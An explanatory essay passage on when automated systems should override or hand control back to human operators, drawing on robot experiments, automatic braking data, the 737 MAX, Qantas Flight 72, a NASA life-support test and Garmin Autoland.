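A person and a machine can each act on the assumption that they are in control. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) calls this an authority conflict. The risk is greatest when each can take control from the other at any time, because control can then pass back and forth indefinitely.

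In one experiment, people steered a ground robot by hand to identify a target. The experimenters then triggered a battery fault, and the robot took back control to return to base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared. Nine of the 13 participants did not realise what had happened and kept trying to identify the target. Eye-tracking showed that these nine had not looked at any of the three signals, because they were concentrating on the robot's video.

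In a second experiment with 11 people, the interface replaced the video for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine immediately let the robot return. The other two said they had understood but thought they still had time. The groups were small, and the experiment doesn't show whether the explanation or the missing video made the difference. Blanking the main view for four seconds would also be a poor way to alert someone driving a car.

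A conflict of this kind contributed to the crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, which killed 264 people. FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, describes how the first officer was landing the aircraft by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and climbing away. He then engaged the autopilot, which began commanding a climb while he pushed the control column forward to descend.

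The first officer's push moved the elevator on the tail, while the autopilot turned the stabiliser, which is about three times as large, in the opposite direction. This continued for about 30 seconds. At first the elevator masked the effect of the stabiliser. The aircraft was designed to silence its audible warning of stabiliser movement while the autopilot was engaged, and the visual indicators were out of the pilots' line of sight in a dark cockpit. Japan's Accident Investigation Commission found that the crew continued the approach unaware of the abnormal stabiliser setting.

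The first officer had switched the autopilot on himself, so it had not overridden anyone. But the case shows how badly a partial override can work, whether the pilot is overriding the system or the system is overriding the pilot. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the control column disconnected the autopilot. In the go-around and landing modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator but not its control of the stabiliser. The designers had assumed that no crew would push against the autopilot for long, but crews had done so in at least two earlier incidents. In 1993 Airbus had offered a modification that would have let a push on the column disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus only recommended the change, and the airline had put it off until later maintenance.

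After the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that a firm enough input from the pilot disconnect the autopilot in every mode. It also recommended an unmistakable alert whenever the stabiliser moves, whatever is moving it.

### Giving control back

The first officer disconnected the autopilot before the crash, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had left it. The captain then took over without knowing its position and was surprised by how strongly the aircraft resisted him. Being told only "you have control" would not have been enough, because an operator who gets control back also needs to know what the machine has done and what condition it has left things in.

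In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) conclude from earlier research that people monitor mode changes poorly and often don't know that one has occurred. A change that the machine starts can also disorient operators and temporarily worsen their performance. O'Hara and Higgins therefore recommend alerting operators to mode changes in a way that interrupts them as little as possible.

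Frequent changes of control make this worse. Suppose a life-support controller takes over when carbon dioxide rises above 3.64 units and gives control back when it falls below the same level. Successive readings of 3.62, 3.66, 3.63, 3.65 and 3.62 would make the controller take over twice and give control back twice.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, as in the drone alerts described earlier. If the controller returned control only below 3.2, it would take over once, at 3.66, and remain in charge through the other readings. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* gives a general form of the rule. If *V(x)* measures how far the system is from the centre of its safe region, and *c* is the value of *V* at the edge, control returns when

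**V(x) ≤ αc**, where α is between 0 and 1

In that design, *V* grows with the square of the distance, so an α of 0.25 means the system must come halfway back to the centre.

Latching, described earlier, is another remedy. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* gives one reason to use it, which is that rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Hobbs and colleagues mention the option of a latch that only a person can release. This gives the operator time to understand the situation, but it doesn't help if the only person who could release the latch is unconscious.

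A wide gap or a long latch also keeps control from a capable operator for longer than necessary. Auto GCAS, the fighter aircraft system, returns control immediately, which suits a pilot who was alert throughout and may have other dangers to deal with. An operator who hasn't been following the situation for half an hour needs longer. A sensible test for returning control would therefore cover the operator as well as the machine, for example by requiring the operator to confirm the handover and give a command that the monitor would accept.

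### Flip-Team

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) weigh the drawbacks of a handover against its benefits. Their method, Flip-Team, assumes that the human and the machine want the same outcome and that only one of them is in control at a time. Each change of control carries a penalty of *h* for the human, who has to shift attention, and *a* for the machine.

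By design, the machine can take control only if the human agrees, but the human can take control without the machine's agreement. People don't always step in when they should, so the model includes an override propensity, *p*, the probability that the human goes through with a takeover.

Let *D* be the amount that human control would save from now on. When the machine is in control, the team has three main options:

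| Option | Expected saving | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 | 0 |
| Human takes over alone | *pD* | *h* |
| Both agree to a handover | *D* | *h + a* |

A takeover by the human alone is better than doing nothing if *D* is at least *h* ÷ *p*, and better than an agreed handover if *D* is at most *a* ÷ (1 − *p*). Both can be true only if

**p ≥ h ÷ (h + a)**

In the simulation, *h* was 0.3 and *a* was 0.2, so the threshold for *p* was 0.6. If *p* is 0.7, the human should take over alone when the saving is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the human and the system should agree on a handover when it is higher. If *p* is below 0.6, a takeover by the human alone is never the best option. In that case, a designer could alert the operator or make it easier to step in.

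Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, that had to descend to a set height. The simulated human corrected errors quickly but at a high cost, while the machine was slower and cheaper. Over 1,000 runs, the average total costs were:

| Strategy | Total cost | Changes of control |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
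| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human in control whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 |

Flip-Team's cost was therefore 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives much larger reductions, 35% and 47%, which don't match these results. The simple rule in the last row did worst, and Banik and Hovakimyan suggest unnecessary changes of control as a reason. But that rule changed control about half as often as Flip-Team, so the timing of the changes must have mattered more than their number.

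No real person took part, and the researchers chose the human's override propensity in advance and gave it to Flip-Team. The descent lasted three seconds, only twice the reaction time assumed for the driver in the earlier braking example. Such a short task provides little evidence about an operator who needs minutes to understand a situation.

Flip-Team also lets only the human take control without consent. Its results support planning handovers around the penalty for switching control and how likely a person is to step in, but not letting a machine override a person who is in control.

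## How much good and how much harm have overrides done?

Flip-Team's results came from a simulation, and many of the probabilities in the earlier examples were assumed. The evidence on automatic emergency braking is better, because millions of cars have had it for years and police reports record many of the crashes it failed to prevent.

### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

Carmakers and NHTSA pool their data in the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. The partnership matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 US states. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017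 to 52% for 2021–2023.

PARTS did not have each car's mileage, so it could not calculate crashes per kilometre. Instead, it compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. If cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, and cars with it did so only 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction would be 49%. This method assumes that automatic braking does not change how often other drivers hit the car from behind.

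That assumption may be wrong. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared crashes per insured vehicle in 22 states between 2010 and 2014. Cars with a collision warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often than the same models without them, but were hit from behind 20% more often. A car that stops sharply is harder for the next driver to avoid. If the PARTS cars were also hit from behind 20% more often, the true reduction would be about 39%, and growth in the comparison group would account for the rest of the measured reduction. However, NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a 50% reduction when using each vehicle's mileage and 48% with the crash-based method, so any distortion is probably small.

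Cicchino's figures also give a rough idea of how much harm offsets the benefit. If a group of cars without the system would hit another vehicle in 100 crashes and be hit in another 100, the same cars with the system would hit another vehicle in 50 fewer crashes and be hit in 20 more, or 30 fewer crashes overall.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) breaks the benefit down by the worst injury in each crash:

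| Type of crash | Worst injury | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | Any or none | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Serious or fatal | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% |

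The benefit is smaller for the most serious crashes, perhaps because many of them involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not built to handle. It is much smaller for pedestrians. Automatic braking also worked less well in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. The confidence intervals are narrow because the dataset is large, but they do not account for bias in the method.

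PARTS knew whether a vehicle came with the system from the factory, but not whether the driver had left it on. The estimates therefore include any protection lost because drivers turned the system off, so they are a fair measure of the effect of installing it.

In Cicchino's study, a warning alone cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, while a warning plus automatic braking cut them by 50%. The difference is in the direction that Inagaki and Sheridan's model predicts, but many of these systems were optional extras, and people who pay for safety equipment may drive differently from those who don't.

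The evidence is weaker for crashes in which a car drifts off the road. PARTS found no significant reduction in these crashes from a lane-departure warning alone, and a reduction of about 5% when the car could also steer itself back. Drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features, so the benefit may be small partly because some systems were switched off.

### Braking for no reason

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating Honda CR-Vs and Accords that braked hard with nothing in front of them. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six crashes among about 1.7 million vehicles. By April 2024 the investigation covered about 3 million vehicles, and Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injury. By then NHTSA had upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is required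 before it can demand a recall.

Honda disputed part of this, suggesting that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits, according to *Honda Preliminary Evaluation PE22003*, a summary of the investigation's first stage. This is possible, because a driver who has not noticed a hazard will think the car braked for no reason. The car's records could settle some of these cases, and American Honda's reply to NHTSA shows that the regulator asked for all stored logs of the braking events.

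Some cases have a known technical cause. In 2015 Honda recalled about 48,000 Acura cars and SUVs worldwide because a metal fence or guardrail beside the road could make the system malfunction while the vehicle ahead was accelerating. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking.

Other investigations end without a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The original complaints concerned cars using features such as adaptive cruise control, so many of these drivers had already let the car control its speed. NHTSA's finding of low hazard does not mean that the braking was justified.

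### The US standard for automatic braking

In 2024 NHTSA adopted a safety standard requiring automatic braking on all new cars and light trucks. The system must operate at up to 90 miles per hour (145 km/h) and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. The standard also includes two tests for false activation (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024, with later amendments).

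In both tests, the car drives at 80 km/h, first over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks, then between two parked cars. To pass, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. That limit is roughly a quarter of the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road.

These tests catch two familiar causes of false braking but provide little evidence about the rest. If a system braked falsely at random once every 10,000 km, a 100-metre test would miss the fault 99.999% of the time. When NHTSA proposed the tests, it described them as a baseline rather than a full check.

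The standard was not yet binding on carmakers in late 2026. On 24 November, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal was open to public comment for 60 days. NHTSA explained that in early tests, the systems in 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. It also asked for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

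A court challenge to the standard was also unresolved, and had been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed extension an "unnecessary delay".

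Demanding better performance at high speed could itself produce more false braking, because the system would have to decide earlier and on weaker evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

The sensor measures angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle more like the earlier 737s. MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when the angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack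 sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes what happened:

1. The day before, engineers had fitted a replacement left-hand sensor. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, and it read about 21 degrees too high.
2. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes.
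3. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began moving the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. The captain pressed the trim switches on his control wheel, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS started again.
5. The captain countered it in this way more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter and did not undo each push.
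6. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

The crew could have stopped MCAS for good with two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, used the switches and reached their destination. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so nobody on Flight 610 knew that it existed. The crew also couldn't stop the stabiliser from moving nose-down by pulling back on the column, as pilots of earlier 737s were used to doing. Boeing had disabled this function while MCAS was active, because otherwise a pilot pulling up into a stall would have stopped MCAS from working.

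Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin countering it within seconds. It tested this assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the shaking control column and conflicting instrument readings that a failed sensor also causes.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, four months after Boeing had reminded pilots about the cutout switches. Soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down twice before the crew used the cutout switches to stop it. The stabiliser was still pointing the nose down, and the crew could now move it back only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still close to take-off power, and the aircraft was flying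 so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the crew from turning the wheel. The flight recorder shows that the electric trim was working again shortly before the end, which also let MCAS push the nose down once more. The aircraft dived, and all 157 people on board died.

Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS. The US board accepted MCAS as a cause but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew, who it believed could have recovered by reducing thrust and following existing procedures. If a trained crew that knew about the switches still lost the aircraft, a designer cannot assume that the operator will undo a false takeover, so *C*, the harm from a false takeover, has to include cases in which the operator fails.

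MCAS also had little expected benefit to weigh against that harm. It was meant for flight conditions that airline pilots rarely enter, so *G* multiplied by the probability of a real need was small on an ordinary climb. By the reasoning in the earlier section, the system should have required very strong evidence before acting, but it acted on one reading.

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The redesign changed MCAS in four ways:

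| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sensor | Two sensors; MCAS shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again and again | Acts once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Strength | Could overpower a pilot pulling on the column | Always leaves the pilot enough control through the column |
| Information | Not in the manuals; sensor-disagreement alert inactive on many aircraft | In the manuals and simulator training; alert active on all aircraft |

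In effect, the new MCAS uses two-out-of-two voting. When the sensors disagree, the aircraft loses MCAS for the rest of the flight, but pilots can manage without it.

### Qantas Flight 72

More sensors alone would not have been enough. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, had three independent units supplying its angle of attack but still dived twice. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report on the accident in 2011.

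The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Its processor was putting one measurement's label on another's value, so an altitude could reach the flight control computers as an angle of attack. Some of the false angles were above 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2.

The flight control computers were supposed to filter out such errors. For most measurements they used the middle of the three values, which one bad unit can't distort. For angle of attack they used the average of two values, from sensors on opposite sides of the nose, because a sideways airflow affects the two sides differently. But if one unit reports 2 degrees and the other 50, the average is 26, while the middle value of 2, 2 and 50 is 2.

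A further rule protected the average. If one value suddenly moved away from the others, the computers ignored the new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good ones instead. If the error lasted longer than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. This handled both a single short spike and a lasting failure. But the computers accepted the current readings again when the 1.2 seconds ended, even if a second spike arrived at that moment.

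The computers twice pitched the aircraft down in response to what looked like an imminent stall. In the first dive, two automatic functions combined to move the elevators 10 degrees in the nose-down direction. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew regained control. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again and lost 400 feet.

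The dives threw people and loose objects against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. Many of the injured passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The pilots did not know what had caused the dives or whether there would be another, and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved this way. When another Qantas A330 had the same kind of fault that December, its crew followed the procedure and the plane did not dive. Airbus then rewrote the filter so that repeated spikes could no longer pass. The investigators never established what triggered the original fault.

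### What the failures have in common

The fault in the 737 MAX was visible in the design, because Boeing's software used only one of two available sensors. Comparing the two would have revealed the error on both MAX flights, and on Flight 610 they already disagreed before take-off. The A330's software did compare its sensors, and it failed only when spikes in the data arrived with a particular spacing. The Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s, so this fault was far harder to find by testing than Boeing's.

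Both overrides nevertheless began with bad data, as the *Damgracht*'s engine shutdown did. An angle of attack of 50 degrees is impossible for an airliner in steady cruise, as is one of 75 degrees in a normal climb. A check against the aircraft's speed and motion could have rejected both readings. A steady error of 21 degrees is less obviously impossible, and detecting it requires a second sensor.

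Repeated activation made a recoverable mistake fatal on the MAX. In its safety analysis, Boeing had treated several activations as no worse than one because it assumed the pilot would fully correct each before the next. If the pilot did not, two full activations could move the stabiliser most of the way to its nose-down limit.

An override sometimes needs to act repeatedly. Auto GCAS, the fighter jet system, has to be able to act again if an unconscious pilot's aircraft enters another dive, because that dive is new evidence of danger. MCAS, however, was acting each time on the same stuck reading, which had become no more credible.

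The pilot's resistance was evidence too, and MCAS made no use of it. Suppose that a monitor puts the probability of a real stall at 50%. Suppose also that a pilot would push back against the system 10% of the time in a real stall and 90% of the time in a false alarm. After the pilot has pushed back once, the probability of a real stall is:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

If a second push were independent of the first, the probability would fall to about 1%. Real pilots are less reliable than this, and some have pulled the nose up throughout a real stall. A designer should therefore give the pilot's resistance less weight than the example does, but it should have had some weight by the twentieth correction.

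The more control a system has, the more harm its mistakes can do. Boeing first planned to let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that it would also work at low speed. At Nagoya, as with MCAS, the pilots could not overcome the stabiliser. On the A330 the command was very strong but lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft was high enough to recover from a dive that could have been fatal shortly before landing.

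Whether a protection is classed as hard or soft is a poor predictor of these outcomes. The Airbus protection was harder, since the pilot could not cancel it while it was active. MCAS stopped whenever the captain pressed a switch, but then reactivated.

In all these cases the operators also did not know what was acting on the controls. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, the Qantas pilots could not see why their aircraft had dived, and the Nagoya crew did not realise what position the stabiliser was in. Operators who don't know the cause of a problem may choose a response that works for a few seconds, such as pressing the trim switch, over one that would end it. Explaining the system in advance helps, but the Ethiopian crash shows that this may not be enough when the override has left the machine in a state that is hard to recover from.

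### Why the counts mislead

For automatic braking, we can make only a rough comparison between the crashes an override prevents and the crashes it causes. Cicchino estimated that equipping every US vehicle with a warning and automatic braking could have prevented almost 1 million police-reported crashes in 2014. With about 250 million vehicles on the road, that is about four crashes a year for every 1,000 vehicles. At that rate, the 3 million Hondas under investigation would avoid about 12,000 crashes a year, compared with 47 reported crashes over several years that may be linked to false braking.

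The 12,000 is a statistical estimate, because prevented crashes leave no police reports or identifiable victims. PARTS cannot separate the injury crashes that automatic braking prevented from those it made milder. The 47, by contrast, are individual events with names and dates, but many others may be missing. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, the police may record only a rear-end crash. In the PARTS study, such a crash would fall into the comparison group and slightly raise the apparent benefit of automatic braking.

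To decide whether Honda's system was defective, investigators have to ask whether it could brake falsely less often and still prevent as many crashes. Even a perfect count would show only that the cars were safer with automatic braking than without it, which the regulator does not dispute.

Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* gave 1,294 complaints and 31 crashes, while other reports on the same investigation gave 2,876 complaints and 47 crashes. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists the reference numbers of 1,294 reports made to the regulator, so the larger total probably also includes complaints made only to Honda.

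A separate investigation of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports shows how many reports can reach only the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 106 reports to the regulator and 412 to Honda, or 475 in total after duplicates are removed. Only 43 reports went to both, while 369 (78%) went to Honda alone. However, all three reported crashes were among the reports to the regulator.

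Complaint counts also change for reasons unrelated to the brakes. Complaints to NHTSA about the CR-V and Accord rose from 278 to 1,294 in about two years. Part of the rise may come from more false braking as the cars aged or covered more distance, and part from owners reporting incidents they had ignored until they read about the investigation. Nearly all harmless false activations probably go unreported.

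Insurance claims include minor crashes that are never reported to the police. CollisionWeek reports a 2026 study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, which found up to 39% fewer claims for Mazdas with bundles of crash-avoidance systems. The average claim cost more, partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because many of the cheaper crashes no longer happened. The higher average therefore doesn't show that the systems made crashes worse.

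Aviation keeps much better records than road traffic, but it can also lose the evidence of a near miss. The Lion Air crew who used the cutout switches on the night before Flight 610 reported faults in the speed and altitude instruments when they landed, but did not mention the shaking column or their use of the switches. Engineers worked on those faults, tested the instruments on the ground and released the aircraft for its next flight.

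## What happens when the requirement is keeping a person alive?

The pilots of the 737 MAX were fit to fly, and the software was wrong. But when the requirement is breathable air or enough blood sugar, a violation can disable the person who would otherwise correct it. NASA engineers who built a life-support controller in 1997 made it give way to people, even though this danger seems a strong reason to let the machine take over.

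### NASA's sealed chamber

In autumn 1997, four people lived for 91 days in a closed chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Wheat growing in a second chamber turned carbon dioxide back into enough oxygen for one person, and conventional equipment regenerated the rest. For part of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days, using up oxygen and producing more carbon dioxide for the wheat.

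Software moved the gases between the chambers, an airlock and several tanks. It ran round the clock for 73 days, according to Dorais and colleagues, though the dates given by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, make it about 75. Its design, called 3T, has three tiers:

- The *planner* decides which tasks are needed and when, such as storing oxygen before the next incineration.
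- The *sequencer* breaks each task into steps and chooses the next step from the latest readings.
- The *skill manager* operates the hardware and reads the sensors.

Malin and Schreckenghost (2001), in *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, follow one task down through the tiers. The planner calls for storing oxygen. The sequencer has a buffer tank emptied and the normal oxygen transfer stopped, then keeps checking the reservoir until it is full. The skill manager runs the pump, closes the valve and measures the pressure. Results are passed back up the tiers, so the sequencer can try another step if one fails.

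A person could take over the work of any tier, for example by choosing the overall strategy or ordering the individual steps. Manual commands still passed through the software, which did not overwrite them while manual control was active. Engineers could suspend the automation for one procedure or for a whole subsystem. The software kept monitoring and could still detect a dangerous state, so under manual control it could warn but not override. In the same 1998 paper, however, Dorais and colleagues wanted a Mars rover to veto its driver's dangerous commands.

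### Why the software gave way

The engineers had to interfere with the automation to calibrate sensors and repair equipment. They also adjusted the control strategy throughout, because this was one of the first long tests of biological air recycling. A controller that reversed every unusual command would have made the experiment impossible. Sometimes the automation itself was a hazard, so engineers suspended it to keep it from injecting carbon dioxide while people were in the plant chamber.

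The rule was probably safe enough because the danger developed slowly, though neither paper gives this as a reason for it. If four people each breathe out half a cubic metre of carbon dioxide a day into a sealed space of 200 cubic metres, and all removal stops, the level rises by 1% of the air's volume a day, or about 0.3 mmHg an hour. From 2 mmHg, it would take about three hours to reach NASA's present limit of 3 mmHg, which is long enough to sound an alarm in the control room and fetch an engineer. Some hazards develop faster, and Dorais and colleagues also list reacting quickly to dangerous changes among the things a life-support controller must do.

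The operators were also in no danger themselves. They sat in a control room outside the chamber, so bad air inside it could not have impaired their judgement. On Mars, the people giving the commands would be breathing the air that the software controls.

The test did show that automation saves labour. In earlier tests, engineers had worked two eight-hour shifts a day at the life-support console. The new software needed six to eight hours of their time a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest, for a total of less than 20 hours a week. The comparison may overstate the saving, since the earlier shifts seem to have covered more than gas transfer. Schreckenghost and colleagues also saw a drawback: engineers who are less involved day to day may lose track of the system and get out of practice at handling its faults. If that happens, a rule that relies on human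 judgement becomes less reliable.

Neither paper describes a manual command that endangered the crew, so the test doesn't show how the rule would work in the case that matters most for an override. A later water-recycling system, which no crew depended on, ran for 98.75% of a year and was down for the other four or five days.

In a simulated air system that Malin and Schreckenghost demonstrated in 2001, the software deferred to people on only some failures. It restarted a failed blower by itself but asked a person to restart a failed heat exchanger.

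### The King Air that reported an incapacitated pilot

On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying an empty Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, out of Aspen, Colorado. As the plane climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft's automation then began an emergency descent, selected an airport near Denver and landed there. On the way, it broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were conscious.

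The system is Garmin's Emergency Autoland. The Air Current traces it to a Learjet crash in 1999 that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. That aircraft had lost pressure, and its pilots did not answer air traffic control for nearly four hours before it hit the ground. Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button, and it can also start in three other ways:

1. **Loss of cabin pressure.** King Air magazine (2023) gives the settings for this aircraft. If it is above 20,000 feet and the cabin air becomes as thin as it is at 12,500 feet, the autopilot turns left by 90 degrees, reduces power and descends to 15,000 feet. If the crew does nothing for a minute after it levels off, Autoland begins.
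2. **Erratic flying.** The autopilot levels the aircraft, and Autoland begins if the pilot does not respond.
3. **Inactivity.** After 20 minutes in which nobody has touched the Garmin controls, a message appears. It turns amber with a chime a minute later, and after another 30 seconds it turns red and Autoland begins.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) describes a two-minute delay between automatic activation and the system taking control, in case the activation was accidental. Pilots can also cancel at any time after that by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on its panel. Autoland is therefore easier for a pilot to override than most of the soft protections described earlier.

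All three automatic triggers treat silence as a sign that the pilot cannot respond. According to the published logic, the King Air's crew must have let the waiting time run out, either because they missed the prompt or because they had already decided not to cancel. The system could not distinguish either case from unconsciousness. It could reasonably act as if the pilot were unable to respond, but it also broadcast this as a fact, and emergency crews met the aircraft expecting a patient.

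King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explaining why the pilots left the system on. The aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and nobody knew why the cabin pressure had failed. The pilots also could not keep some of the system's help and decline the rest. Although the system had first overridden them, they then delegated the flying to it, watching it and staying ready to take over.

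### Was it right to leave it on?

The main objection concerns what the regulators had approved. The flight manual for this model limits Autoland's use to emergencies caused by incapacitation. Garmin could certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems because, as Garmin executive Phil Straub told The Air Current, an aircraft that has lost its pilots has little chance of a good outcome.

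The loss that a takeover avoids, *G* in the earlier formula, depends heavily on the pilots' condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that Autoland lands safely 99.9% of the time and fit pilots do so 99.99% of the time. If the pilots are unconscious, Autoland saves nearly everyone who would have died. If they are fit, handing over to Autoland makes a crash ten times as likely. Ice, cloud and an unexplained failure would reduce a real crew's chances, but evidence that Autoland is good enough to replace an unconscious pilot still doesn't show that it is good enough to replace a conscious one.

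Autoland's limits are also more awkward for conscious pilots. During the flight, the King Air's pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another pilot told them they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?* says they could either switch the system off and take an active part, or watch and step in only if something went wrong. Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, and it will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. The Civil Aviation Authority says it does not follow instructions from an aircraft's collision-warning system, but IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for the controllers' international federation, says it can.

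In *He Says, She Says*, flight instructors Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about the crew's decision. Joe thinks the flight never needed saving, and he worries that praise for it will teach pilots to reach for buttons instead of flying. When he trains people for sudden pressure loss, those who turn first to the automation do worst and often press the wrong buttons. Deanna thinks the decision was correct, though not the only correct one, because the crew had information that nobody else had. She would probably have switched the system off herself. Joe's evidence applies more to pilots who have to program an autopilot in a hurry than to pilots who leave a working system alone.

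The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation, but there appears to be no published finding on the crew's decision. The agency told The Air Current that it does not object to crews using emergency equipment to prevent a serious incident, provided the equipment works as designed and meets the safety rules. Garmin said it would learn from the event.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and this was still its only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A single success is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%, so evidence that the system is reliable has to come mostly from its flight tests. The count of one evidently leaves out brief activations. IFATCA describes a September 2024 flight in which an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet on approach to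 Austin. Autoland came on twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft.

### Insulin pumps that stop themselves

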